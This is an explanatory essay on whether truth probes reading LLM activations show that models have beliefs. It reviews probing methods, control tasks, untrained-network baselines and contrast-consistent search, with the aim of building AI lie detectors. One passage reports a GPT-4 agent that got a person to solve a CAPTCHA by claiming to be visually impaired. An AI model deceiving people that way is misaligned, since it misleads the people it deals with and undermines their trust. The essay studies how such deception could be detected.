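# Whether tracking a fact is enough for an AI system to believe it

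## The question, and an argument from tracking to belief

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Researchers can read facts off the numbers inside such a network, such as whether a sentence it has just processed is true or which squares of a game board hold black pieces. Many of them describe what they find in terms of belief. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wanted techniques for determining whether a given model believes a given statement. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) titled their paper *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. Others doubt that the word applies. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from "significant uncertainty" about whether it usefully describes these systems, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that ascribing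 beliefs to artificial agents risks treating them as human.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, whether or not they reflect on it. Most people, for example, believe that they have a head but seldom think about it. The question here is whether an AI system's internal state is a belief about a fact just because it reliably correlates with that fact.

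### A model, an activation and a probe

Suppose a language model is given the sentence "Toronto is in Canada". Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations that every layer performs. An attention mechanism moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Canada" depends on "Toronto", and then a small network transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every token that might come next. After "The city of Toronto is in", a good model gives "Canada" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one.

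The model gets good at this through training. It predicts the next word of some existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, called weights, so that the actual next word would get a slightly higher probability another time. Developers usually add a second phase to push the model towards answers that people or other AI systems rate highly. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that neither phase directly pressures the model to represent the world or the truth.

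Herrmann and Levinstein think some sceptics confuse what a language model's training aims at with how the model achieves it when they conclude that it cannot know or believe anything because it only predicts sequences. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, and humans track the truth in some domains because doing so improved their fitness. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out one way something similar could happen in a network. They trained a toy single-layer model on text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones. Telling the two apart helps the model predict such text, because the truth of one statement is a clue to what the next will be. The model first memorised individual facts, within a few training steps, and only much later came to separate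 true from false.

An activation is the pattern of numbers inside the network while it processes a particular input. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at such a list what it has to do with Toronto, so researchers train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to detect this.

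Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a recent example of the procedure. They took 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, from a collection that Marks and Tegmark had put together. They ran each one through the model and recorded the activation over the closing full stop. Attention passes information only forwards, so the last token can draw on the whole sentence. Then they set 478 sentences aside and trained a probe on the remaining 1,116. If h is the activation for a sentence and μ is the average activation over the training sentences, the probe computes

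p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 adjustable numbers. The probe multiplies w with h − μ entry by entry and adds up the products to get a single score. The function σ then converts that score to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts w over 1,000 small steps to bring these outputs closer to the researchers' "true" and "false" labels. The list w is called a "truth direction" because it defines a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a sentence lies.

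The probe receives only the activation, not the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to a device that infers from a brain scan alone whether someone considering a claim takes it to be true. The test uses the 478 sentences left out of training. Poulis and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. On the simple city sentences, the probes came close to 1 from the fourth layer onwards.

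The probe outputs "true" when the model is given "Toronto is in Canada" and "false" when the model is given "Chicago is in Canada". Across many sentences of this kind, the probe is nearly always right.

The words "of this kind" matter because some of the probes failed when Poulis and colleagues tried them on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones, while probes from the middle layers did well. The early probes must have been detecting something that goes with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested a candidate, the close association between words such as "Paris" and "France", which is there whether or not the sentence contains "not".

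### Vehicle, content and attitude

A hiker has pencilled a cross on her map. The cross is graphite on paper, and by her own convention it means that there is a well at that spot. How she uses it is a separate question. She may rely on it and set out with an empty bottle, she may have marked a guess that she wants to check, or she may be planning to dig a well there.

The graphite is the vehicle, the physical thing that represents. The content is that there is a well at the spot. The attitude is how the hiker holds that content, whether she believes it, supposes it, or intends to make it true. Any one of the three can change while the others stay the same. A pin on a phone screen could replace the graphite, and the same graphite cross on a friend's map might mark a campsite. If there turns out to be no well, a hiker who believed there was one was wrong, but a hiker who intends to dig one has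 made no mistake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is supposed to fit the world and is true or false accordingly, while a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied depending on whether the world comes to fit it.

Everyday reports of people's mental states leave out the vehicle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". This names a subject, an attitude and a proposition, which is the content, and we can understand it without knowing what is going on in Ahmed's brain. In probing, researchers have exact values for the vehicle but have to work out the content and the attitude. In the Toronto case, the vehicle is the activation, the candidate content is that Toronto is in Canada, and the candidate attitude is belief. The position along the truth direction is only part of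 that vehicle. It marks a proposition as true, and some other part of the activation has to specify which proposition.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) calls this work propositional interpretability. He defines it as interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards propositions, such as belief, desire or subjective probability. He distinguishes this from finding out which concepts are active in a system. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is not enough either. A lending system may represent that banks often deny loans to members of some group, and it makes a great difference whether this is a belief about the world or a goal. Chalmers's long-term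 aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess".

He also offers a way to avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds. He thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70, and that we can attribute "generalized" propositional attitudes to it without attributing a mind. This makes the project easier to start, but it leaves the question about belief open, because generalized attitudes are defined so that a thermostat can have them.

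### The argument in three steps

Let p be the proposition that Toronto is in Canada. The argument from a probe result to a belief runs as follows.

1. An internal state of the model reliably tracks whether p.
2. So the state represents that p.
3. So the model believes that p when the state is present.

Herrmann and Levinstein come close to this argument when they write that if researchers find an internal representation of truth, "then it makes sense to attribute beliefs to LLMs". But they count something as an internal representation of truth only if the model also uses it to work out what to output, and accuracy is just one of their four requirements for a belief-like representation. The argument without these additions is still worth examining, because doing so shows what a successful probe would establish by itself and what the additions have to contribute.

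The step from 1 to 2 concerns what the model's state represents. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they concede that they cannot distinguish truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed". The state might represent that people generally accept that Toronto is in Canada. A model in that state could still have a belief, but it would be about people's opinions, not about where Toronto is.

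In one sense of "represents", this step cannot fail. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word, and finds that the loosest usage is fairly common in machine learning. On that usage, a state represents whatever it carries information about, roughly as a person's heart rate represents excitement, so step 2 adds nothing to step 1. But Baker and colleagues point out that this usage gives no account of misrepresentation and no clear answer to what a particular state is about. Beliefs can be false, and they are about some things and not others, so most of the argument for step 3 still has to be made.

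The step from 2 to 3 concerns the model's attitude to what it represents. Even if the state does represent that Toronto is in Canada, the model may only be supposing this for the length of an argument, or representing it as what a character in a story would say. This is plausible because *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that language models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it.

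Some systems seem to represent things without believing anything. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field points downwards as well as north, so the magnets guide the bacteria into deeper water, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske holds that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, but denies that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such states and cannot learn by association. He adds that exactly how much of this a creature needs in order to have beliefs is a dispute about terminology. If he is right, step 3 may have no sharp answer for some systems, even when we know all the facts about them.

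### What depends on the answer

Accusing a model of lying presupposes that it has beliefs. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner has still lied. A lie detector for AI systems would therefore have to compare a model's output with what the model believes, rather than with the facts. *The Geometry of Truth* was written with lying by AI systems in mind. It cites a 2023 OpenAI report in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to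 solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, by saying that it was a human with impaired vision.

Either of the two ways the argument can fail would make such a detector flag some honest answers as lies. It would flag unpopular answers if the state it relies on tracked common opinion, and answers from a model working through a hypothetical case if that state held suppositions. Herrmann and Levinstein also raise a more everyday concern. If companies let language models interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire, somebody will want to know whether the reasons a model gives are the ones it acted on.

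Beliefs also play a role in some accounts of which beings have moral standing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that leading theories of mental states and of wellbeing together imply that things can already go well or badly for certain AI systems. On one family of wellbeing theories, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it desires. Belief is relevant to these theories because many philosophers define desire and belief together, so that to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Having beliefs would not be enough for moral standing, and Goldstein and Levinstein allow that moral standing may also require full-fledged consciousness.

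Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are programs that wrap a language model in a larger structure with a written memory. Their best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory file, which anyone can open and read. The language model inside the agent has no such file, so any evidence that it believes something has to come from its behaviour or activations.

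## What it is for an internal state to track a fact

The argument from a probe result to a belief starts from the premise that a state of the model reliably tracks a fact. Many things without beliefs also track facts. Where winters are cold, a tree usually adds one ring every year, so the number of rings tracks the tree's age. The mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature of the room. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the further examples of fingerprints on a gun, tracks in the snow and the light of a distant star, which depends on the star's chemistry. Whether tracking is even a first step towards belief depends on how strictly we define tracking, and philosophers' definitions differ.

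### Dretske's definition

The strictest definition is Dretske's own, from the 1981 book that the *Précis* summarises. Let S be a state, p a possible fact, and k whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. S carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | S and k) = 1, while P(p | k) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes it certain that there is some, and the receiver did not already know this. Background knowledge can also add to the information a signal carries. If a chess player knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares, the news that it is not on the first carries the information that it is on the second. An onlooker without that background knowledge learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

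Dretske requires a probability of 1 because anything lower has odd results. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A state could then carry the information that a ball is red (0.91) and the information that it is heavy (0.91) without carrying the information that it is red and heavy, since the probability of both together can be as low as 0.82. Information could also be lost in copying. If C makes B 91% likely and B makes A 91% likely, A may be less than 90% likely given C, though each step meets the threshold. And having the information would no longer be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a ball blindly from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones would have the information that it is red, but would not know that it is.

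It follows that information in this sense is never false, since S carries the information that p only if p is true. Dretske welcomes this, and compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so his theory of belief needs something more. He looks for it in what a state acquires the function of indicating during learning.

Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 also means that very little carries information. He treats some background conditions as fixed, such as the wiring of a doorbell, so the mere possibility of a short circuit doesn't stop the bell from carrying information. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, replies that children sometimes ring and run away even when the wiring works, so a ringing bell doesn't make it certain that a visitor is at the door. Suppes, in *Probability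 and information*, also considered the requirement a mistake, but not one that ruins Dretske's general plan. Under this requirement, a state that accompanies 999 true sentences and one false one doesn't carry the information that any of them is true, unless the exception comes from a breakdown in the background conditions.

### Looser definitions

Scarantino proposes instead that a state carries information about p whenever it changes the probability of p, relative to some background data. Unlike Dretske's definition, his separates how much the state raises the probability of p from how high that probability then is. Dark clouds in May, for example, may make snow ten times as likely as it was and still leave it very unlikely.

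Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, averages over all the cases, including those in which the state is absent. It starts from the uncertainty about whether p, measured in bits:

H(p) = −P(p) log₂ P(p) − P(not p) log₂ P(not p).

H(p), the uncertainty about whether p is true, is 1 bit when p is as likely to be true as false, and 0 when we are certain whether p is true. The mutual information between S and p is H(p) minus the average uncertainty about p that remains once we know whether S is present.

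A fourth version replaces the probability with a counterfactual: S would be absent if p were false. Dretske uses this to exclude coincidences. His thermometer reads 72°F, and it is 72°F both in his room and in yours. The thermometer carries information only about his room, because the reading would have been different if his room had been colder, but not if yours had been. If the two rooms had happened to match all year, a table of past readings could not have shown which room's temperature the thermometer was tracking.

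Applying the counterfactual to a language model takes care, because the result depends on when the fact would have changed. If Toronto had never been in Canada, people would have written different texts, and a model trained on them would presumably respond differently to "Toronto is in Canada". But if the border had moved last night, a model trained last year would respond exactly as before. Truth-probing experiments normally test neither case, since researchers change the sentence and not the facts. Such an experiment can therefore show only that a state tracks whether the sentence the model is processing is true, over some range of sentences.

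For probe results, then, a loose definition of tracking is the useful one. A state tracks whether p, in a given population of cases, if it is present more often when p is true than when p is false, and if this difference is not a coincidence, so that it also holds for new cases from the same population. A position along a truth direction is a matter of degree, so "present" there means above some threshold. How well the state tracks whether p depends on how often it is present when p is true and how often it is present when p is false.

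### One state in two populations

Suppose a state is present for 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones. The table shows what follows for two collections of 1,000 statements each.

| | Half are true | One in ten is true |
|---|---|---|
| True statements with the state | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| False statements with the state | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| P(true) before we look at the state | 0.5 | 0.1 |
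| P(true) given the state | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |

In the first collection, the state is present for 500 statements, 450 of which are true. Knowing whether the state is present reduces our uncertainty about whether a statement is true from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. In the second collection, the state is present for 90 true statements and 90 false ones, so a statement is equally likely to be true or false when the state is present. The model is the same in both cases, but the second collection has more false statements, and the state is still present for 10% of them.

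The measures can change in different directions. From the first collection to the second, the probability of truth given the state and the mutual information both fall, but the factor by which the state multiplies the probability of truth rises from 1.8 to 5. The measure that Poulis and colleagues used, the chance that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one, is 0.9 in both. This can matter a great deal for a lie detector. If a state is present for 90% of lies and 10% of honest answers, and one answer in a hundred is a lie, only about one in twelve of the answers the detector flags is a lie.

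So far the two rates have stayed the same, but they can also change from one population to another, so a claim that a state tracks truth is incomplete unless it names a population. Many trees near the equator form no yearly rings, so counting rings there does not reveal a tree's age. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) studied probes that detect harmful requests to a language model. A threshold that worked on one dataset did not work on another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The early-layer truth probes that went wrong on negated sentences are another example.

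### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as a function of the model, the probe and the datasets used to train each. In *DirectProbe*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) trained the same probe several times to distinguish the meanings of prepositions, and its accuracy varied by as much as 8% between runs.

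Belinkov discusses the interpretation that a probe estimates the mutual information between the activation and the property. One difficulty is that the model computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the property than the input does. If the facts are fixed, the sentence determines whether it is true, so a unique serial number for each sentence would have as much mutual information with truth as any activation could. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make the point with an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version because the measure does not account for the work of decrypting it.

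They use a measure of usable information instead, which limits what the reader of the activations may do. Choose a family V of probes, for instance all linear ones. Let H_V(z | h) be the lowest average surprise about the property z that any probe in V can achieve from the activation h, where surprise is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The usable information is

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h),

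where H_V(z) is the same quantity for a probe that receives no activation. Serial numbers assigned at random are nearly useless to a linear probe faced with new sentences, while a good model's activations may be very useful to it. This fits the intuition that the model has done some work. It also makes the result relative to a choice of reader, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately take no position on which family is the right one. For belief, the reader of most interest is presumably the rest of the model, since that is what would have to act on the state.

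A powerful probe can learn so much of a task itself that its success is no longer evidence about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random category, so that "cat" might be labelled a preposition wherever it occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe can only get such labels right by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

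A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. It was hardly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising the control labels. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word.

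*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents control tasks as the check on probe accuracy, but they have had critics from early on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline, but objects that random labels create a task unlike natural language, one that a pure memoriser does best. According to Belinkov, it contradicts the usual advice about probes by recommending the most complex one available for estimating how much information an activation contains. That is reasonable for measuring how much information is there at all, but poor advice for finding out what the model has made easy to read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids choosing between accuracy and simplicity by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels, including those needed for the probe, so memorising the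 labels raises the count.

Memorised labels are less of a worry for truth probes, because researchers test them on sentences that were not in their training data. A probe trained on shuffled labels could only guess on those sentences. But a probe can still learn which words tend to go with "true". To measure how well wording alone predicts the labels, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the text of Marks and Tegmark's statements, using only counts of short sequences of letters and words and no language model. The classifiers were close to chance on most of the datasets, but they scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. A high score on those statements is therefore little evidence that a truth probe detects anything beyond the wording.

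The same comparison makes another of Marks and Tegmark's results more impressive. Garg trained his text classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. It scored 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5. The truth probes had scored 0.97 on the same test. Garg treats the text score as a floor and the best possible score as a ceiling, and asks how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

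(0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

The activations must be tracking something that true statements about numbers and about Spanish have in common, and the kind of wording Garg counted does not explain it. Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status did worse by this standard. They scored between 0.94 and 0.98, but classifiers given only the conversation text scored between 0.92 and 0.98.

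A probe's score can also fall because the best possible score has fallen. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies and probed the largest network for the total precision of those studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score possible from the data also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still achieved about the same share of the best possible score, so the drop doesn't show that the network's representation had broken down. A failed probe can also mislead. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails to find a property, this shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

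### Probes on untrained networks

A more drastic check is to run the probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper, takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analysis of its brain scan found regions that responded to them. The paper reports a similar test on BERT, an older language model. Linear probes used BERT's activations to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and they did much better than chance at every layer. When the experiment was repeated on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the trained model's scores were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer.

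A probe can learn from examples to detect praise even in a network with random weights, because the network still turns each word into its own list of numbers, and the average over a sentence keeps some trace of which words were in it. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports a similar result for a network that designs drug molecules. Probes recovered every chemical property tested about as well from an untrained copy as from the trained network. The description of the atoms that goes into the network already contained most of the information the probes needed.

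Other properties do depend on training. When *Dead Salmons* probed a small language model for the coordinates of places, the probes did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on randomised ones, although much of the geography was already in the lists of numbers representing individual words. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that probes for the board in the game Othello fail on an untrained network.

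The copies of BERT with random weights still meet the loose definition of tracking. Their activations differ between positive and negative sentences, and the difference also appears in sentences the probe was not trained on. If tracking in this sense were enough for belief, these random networks would have beliefs about film reviews.

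## Why tracking leaves content open

Truth probes do better on the untrained-network test than the probes for praise in film reviews. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on statements about animals. The probes did little or no better than guessing, with scores between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 on the trained model. So training had produced something that closely tracks whether these statements are true. But anything that tracks truth this closely also tracks other properties, and some of them just as closely. This leads to an objection to the step from tracking to representing:

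1. A state that tracks one property also tracks others, some of them at least as well.
2. Representing one of these properties is different from representing another.
3. If tracking alone gave a state its content, nothing would make the state represent one of these properties rather than the others.
4. A belief has one content rather than another, at least to the extent that some circumstances would make it false.
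5. So a state is not a belief just because it tracks a fact.

The fourth premise allows beliefs to be vague. Someone can believe that a friend is tall without having an exact height in mind. But some heights would make the belief false, and if none did, it would be hard to say what the person believed.

### Horses, cows and mistakes

Suppose a farmer's brain enters a certain state, H, whenever she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow at the far end of a field at night. We would naturally say that H represents a horse, and that she sometimes mistakes a cow for one. But H tracks the category "horse or distant cow at night" perfectly, which is better than it tracks horses. If H represented whatever it tracked best, it would represent that combined category, and the farmer would never be wrong.

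The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise it against the hypothesis that large AI models are converging on a representation of a single underlying reality. The evidence for the hypothesis is that different models increasingly group the same inputs together. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity doesn't establish what any state in these models represents, or when it is in error.

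We can redescribe any mistake in the farmer's way. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, a state was present for 450 of the 500 true ones and 50 of the 500 false ones. If its presence represents that a statement is true, it is wrong 50 times. If its presence represents that a statement is either true or relevantly like those 50, it is never wrong. The counts are the same on both descriptions, so we can't use them to determine whether there were 50 mistakes or none. Dretske's strict definition of information doesn't help, because it makes error impossible.

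A theory of belief has to allow for mistakes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) adopt the philosopher Harding's condition that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it could also misrepresent that property.

A state need not represent its usual cause, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is mostly running from the wind, but it would be odd to conclude that its alarm represents wind. We could count only what causes the state in good conditions, such as daylight and close range, but then we would need to say what makes conditions good. Night is a bad time for recognising horses, but a good one for recognising things that are a horse or a cow at night. To choose daylight, we must already have decided that H is about horses.

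Levinstein and Herrmann describe a stock forecaster whose predictions rely entirely on an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle expects a price to rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. They use the case to argue that a probe's outputs need not be the model's own opinions, even if those outputs are accurate and come entirely from the model's activations. The case is also a counterexample to inferring a belief's content from what it tracks, because the uncle's belief that a price will rise reliably tracks a fall.

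### From the horse to the retina

Light bounces off the horse and forms a pattern on the farmer's retina, which leads to H in her brain. H tracks every link in this causal chain, and it tracks the later links more closely, since a good enough replica of a horse would reflect similar light and also produce H. Landau and Keren ask why one of these links rather than another should determine H's content. Philosophers often call this the distance problem.

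The marine bacteria with built-in magnets raise the same question. Their magnets track the local magnetic field better than they track safe water. In the southern hemisphere the field points upwards, so a northern bacterium moved there would swim up towards the oxygen. We could say that its magnets misrepresent the direction of safe water, or that they correctly represent the direction of the field.

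For a language model, the chain runs from Toronto, through what people have written about it, to the tokens the model is processing. A state that tracks "Toronto is in Canada" might therefore be about the place, what texts say or a pattern of tokens. Some states clearly reflect the tokens most. When Marks and Tegmark took activations over a statement's last word instead of its closing full stop, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected only which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

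If a state's content is whatever the state tracks best, truth can never be a better candidate than a fact about the input tokens. The input determines the model's activations, so for any state there is a set of token sequences that produce it, and the state tracks membership of that set without error.

People's brain states similarly track what reaches their senses more closely than they track horses, yet people have beliefs about horses. The distance problem therefore shows that a state's content depends on more than how closely it tracks things, in both people and models. It doesn't show that a model's states are only about text.

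### Properties that accompany truth

Properties can also occur together without lying on the same causal chain. Every vertebrate with a heart has kidneys, so among vertebrates a state that tracks having a heart also tracks having kidneys. Many properties accompany truth in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven that a truth probe might have found instead of truth, including being true and easily verified online, being true and commonly believed, and being believed by some particular person.

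The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues separated true statements from false ones because this helped it predict the next statement. Its state might therefore represent that the text is reliable, rather than that the statement is true.

Four candidates come apart on statements like these:

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Easily verified online? | Likely to be asserted in text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
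| Toronto is in Canada. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicago is in Canada. | No | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bats are blind. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Milky Way has an even number of stars. | Nobody knows | No | No | No |

Test sets for truth probes consist mostly of statements like the first two. Suppose the labels "true" and "widely believed" agree on 980 statements in a set of 1,000. The probe's answer on each of those 980 is right by both labels or wrong by both, so only the other 20 can make its accuracy on truth differ from its accuracy on popular belief, by at most two percentage points. A probe that scores 96% on truth must score between 94% and 98% on popular belief. Zhou and Srikumar found a larger difference than this between training runs of the same probe.

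The 20 statements are more informative by themselves, because the truth differs from popular belief on every one of them. A test set of only such statements would separate the two properties much better than a larger set of ordinary ones.

### Truth probes from 2022 to 2024

Early truth probes ran into this problem. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a collection of 6,084 statements on six topics, most of them from tables of facts. They made false statements by taking a value from the wrong row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They then trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b. OPT-6.7b itself did only slightly better than guessing when they showed it a few examples and asked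 it to judge the statements.

Some of Azaria and Mitchell's results suggest that the probe was not measuring the probability the model assigned to a sentence. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times as high as "The world is round and rotates", but the probe scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. Other results make it doubtful that the probe was measuring truth. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" 0.99, but "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for the same thing, only 0.05. When Azaria and Mitchell tested it on 245 statements generated by the model, it classified about 70% as true, although slightly under half were. They thought this might mean that the probe classified any plausible sentence as true.

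Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA-30b, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which were rare in the original collection. Accuracy was 81–83% on ordinary scientific facts but 37–41% on their negations. They then added the ordinary versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

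A probe for "true and contains no negation", one of the eleven candidates, would call every negated statement false and get about half of them right. To score as low as 37%, a probe has to call many true negated statements false and many false ones true. This fits better with a probe that tracks close association between words, which is also the candidate for the early-layer probes that failed on negated sentences.

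Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. Their worry was that people cannot label statements whose truth they don't know, and may one day want to ask a model about exactly those. Instead of labels, they relied on the fact that a yes-no question and its two answers have a logical structure. They gave the model each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From the activations they subtracted the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe then assigned each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training reduced the quantity

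[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises uncertain answers, particularly giving 0.5 to everything. The formula does not use the correct answer. Burns and colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search, and reasoned that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. The method also remained accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt seemed to have changed the model's answers without changing what it internally took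 to be true.

However, the formula cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, because if the two probabilities add up to 1, swapping them leaves both terms unchanged. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of true and false gave the higher accuracy, but they also described how statements joined by "and" could in principle show which assignment is correct.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much more general. For any yes-no feature of the questions, let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. If p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h, the first term becomes [h − h]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. So a probe for any such feature can get a perfect score, and which feature the training finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

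They confirmed this with film reviews and a model called Chinchilla. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, and many of them perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was still there.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than finding a representation of what she thinks. This is another case of the distance problem, because Alice's opinion and the pair of tokens are at opposite ends of the chain.

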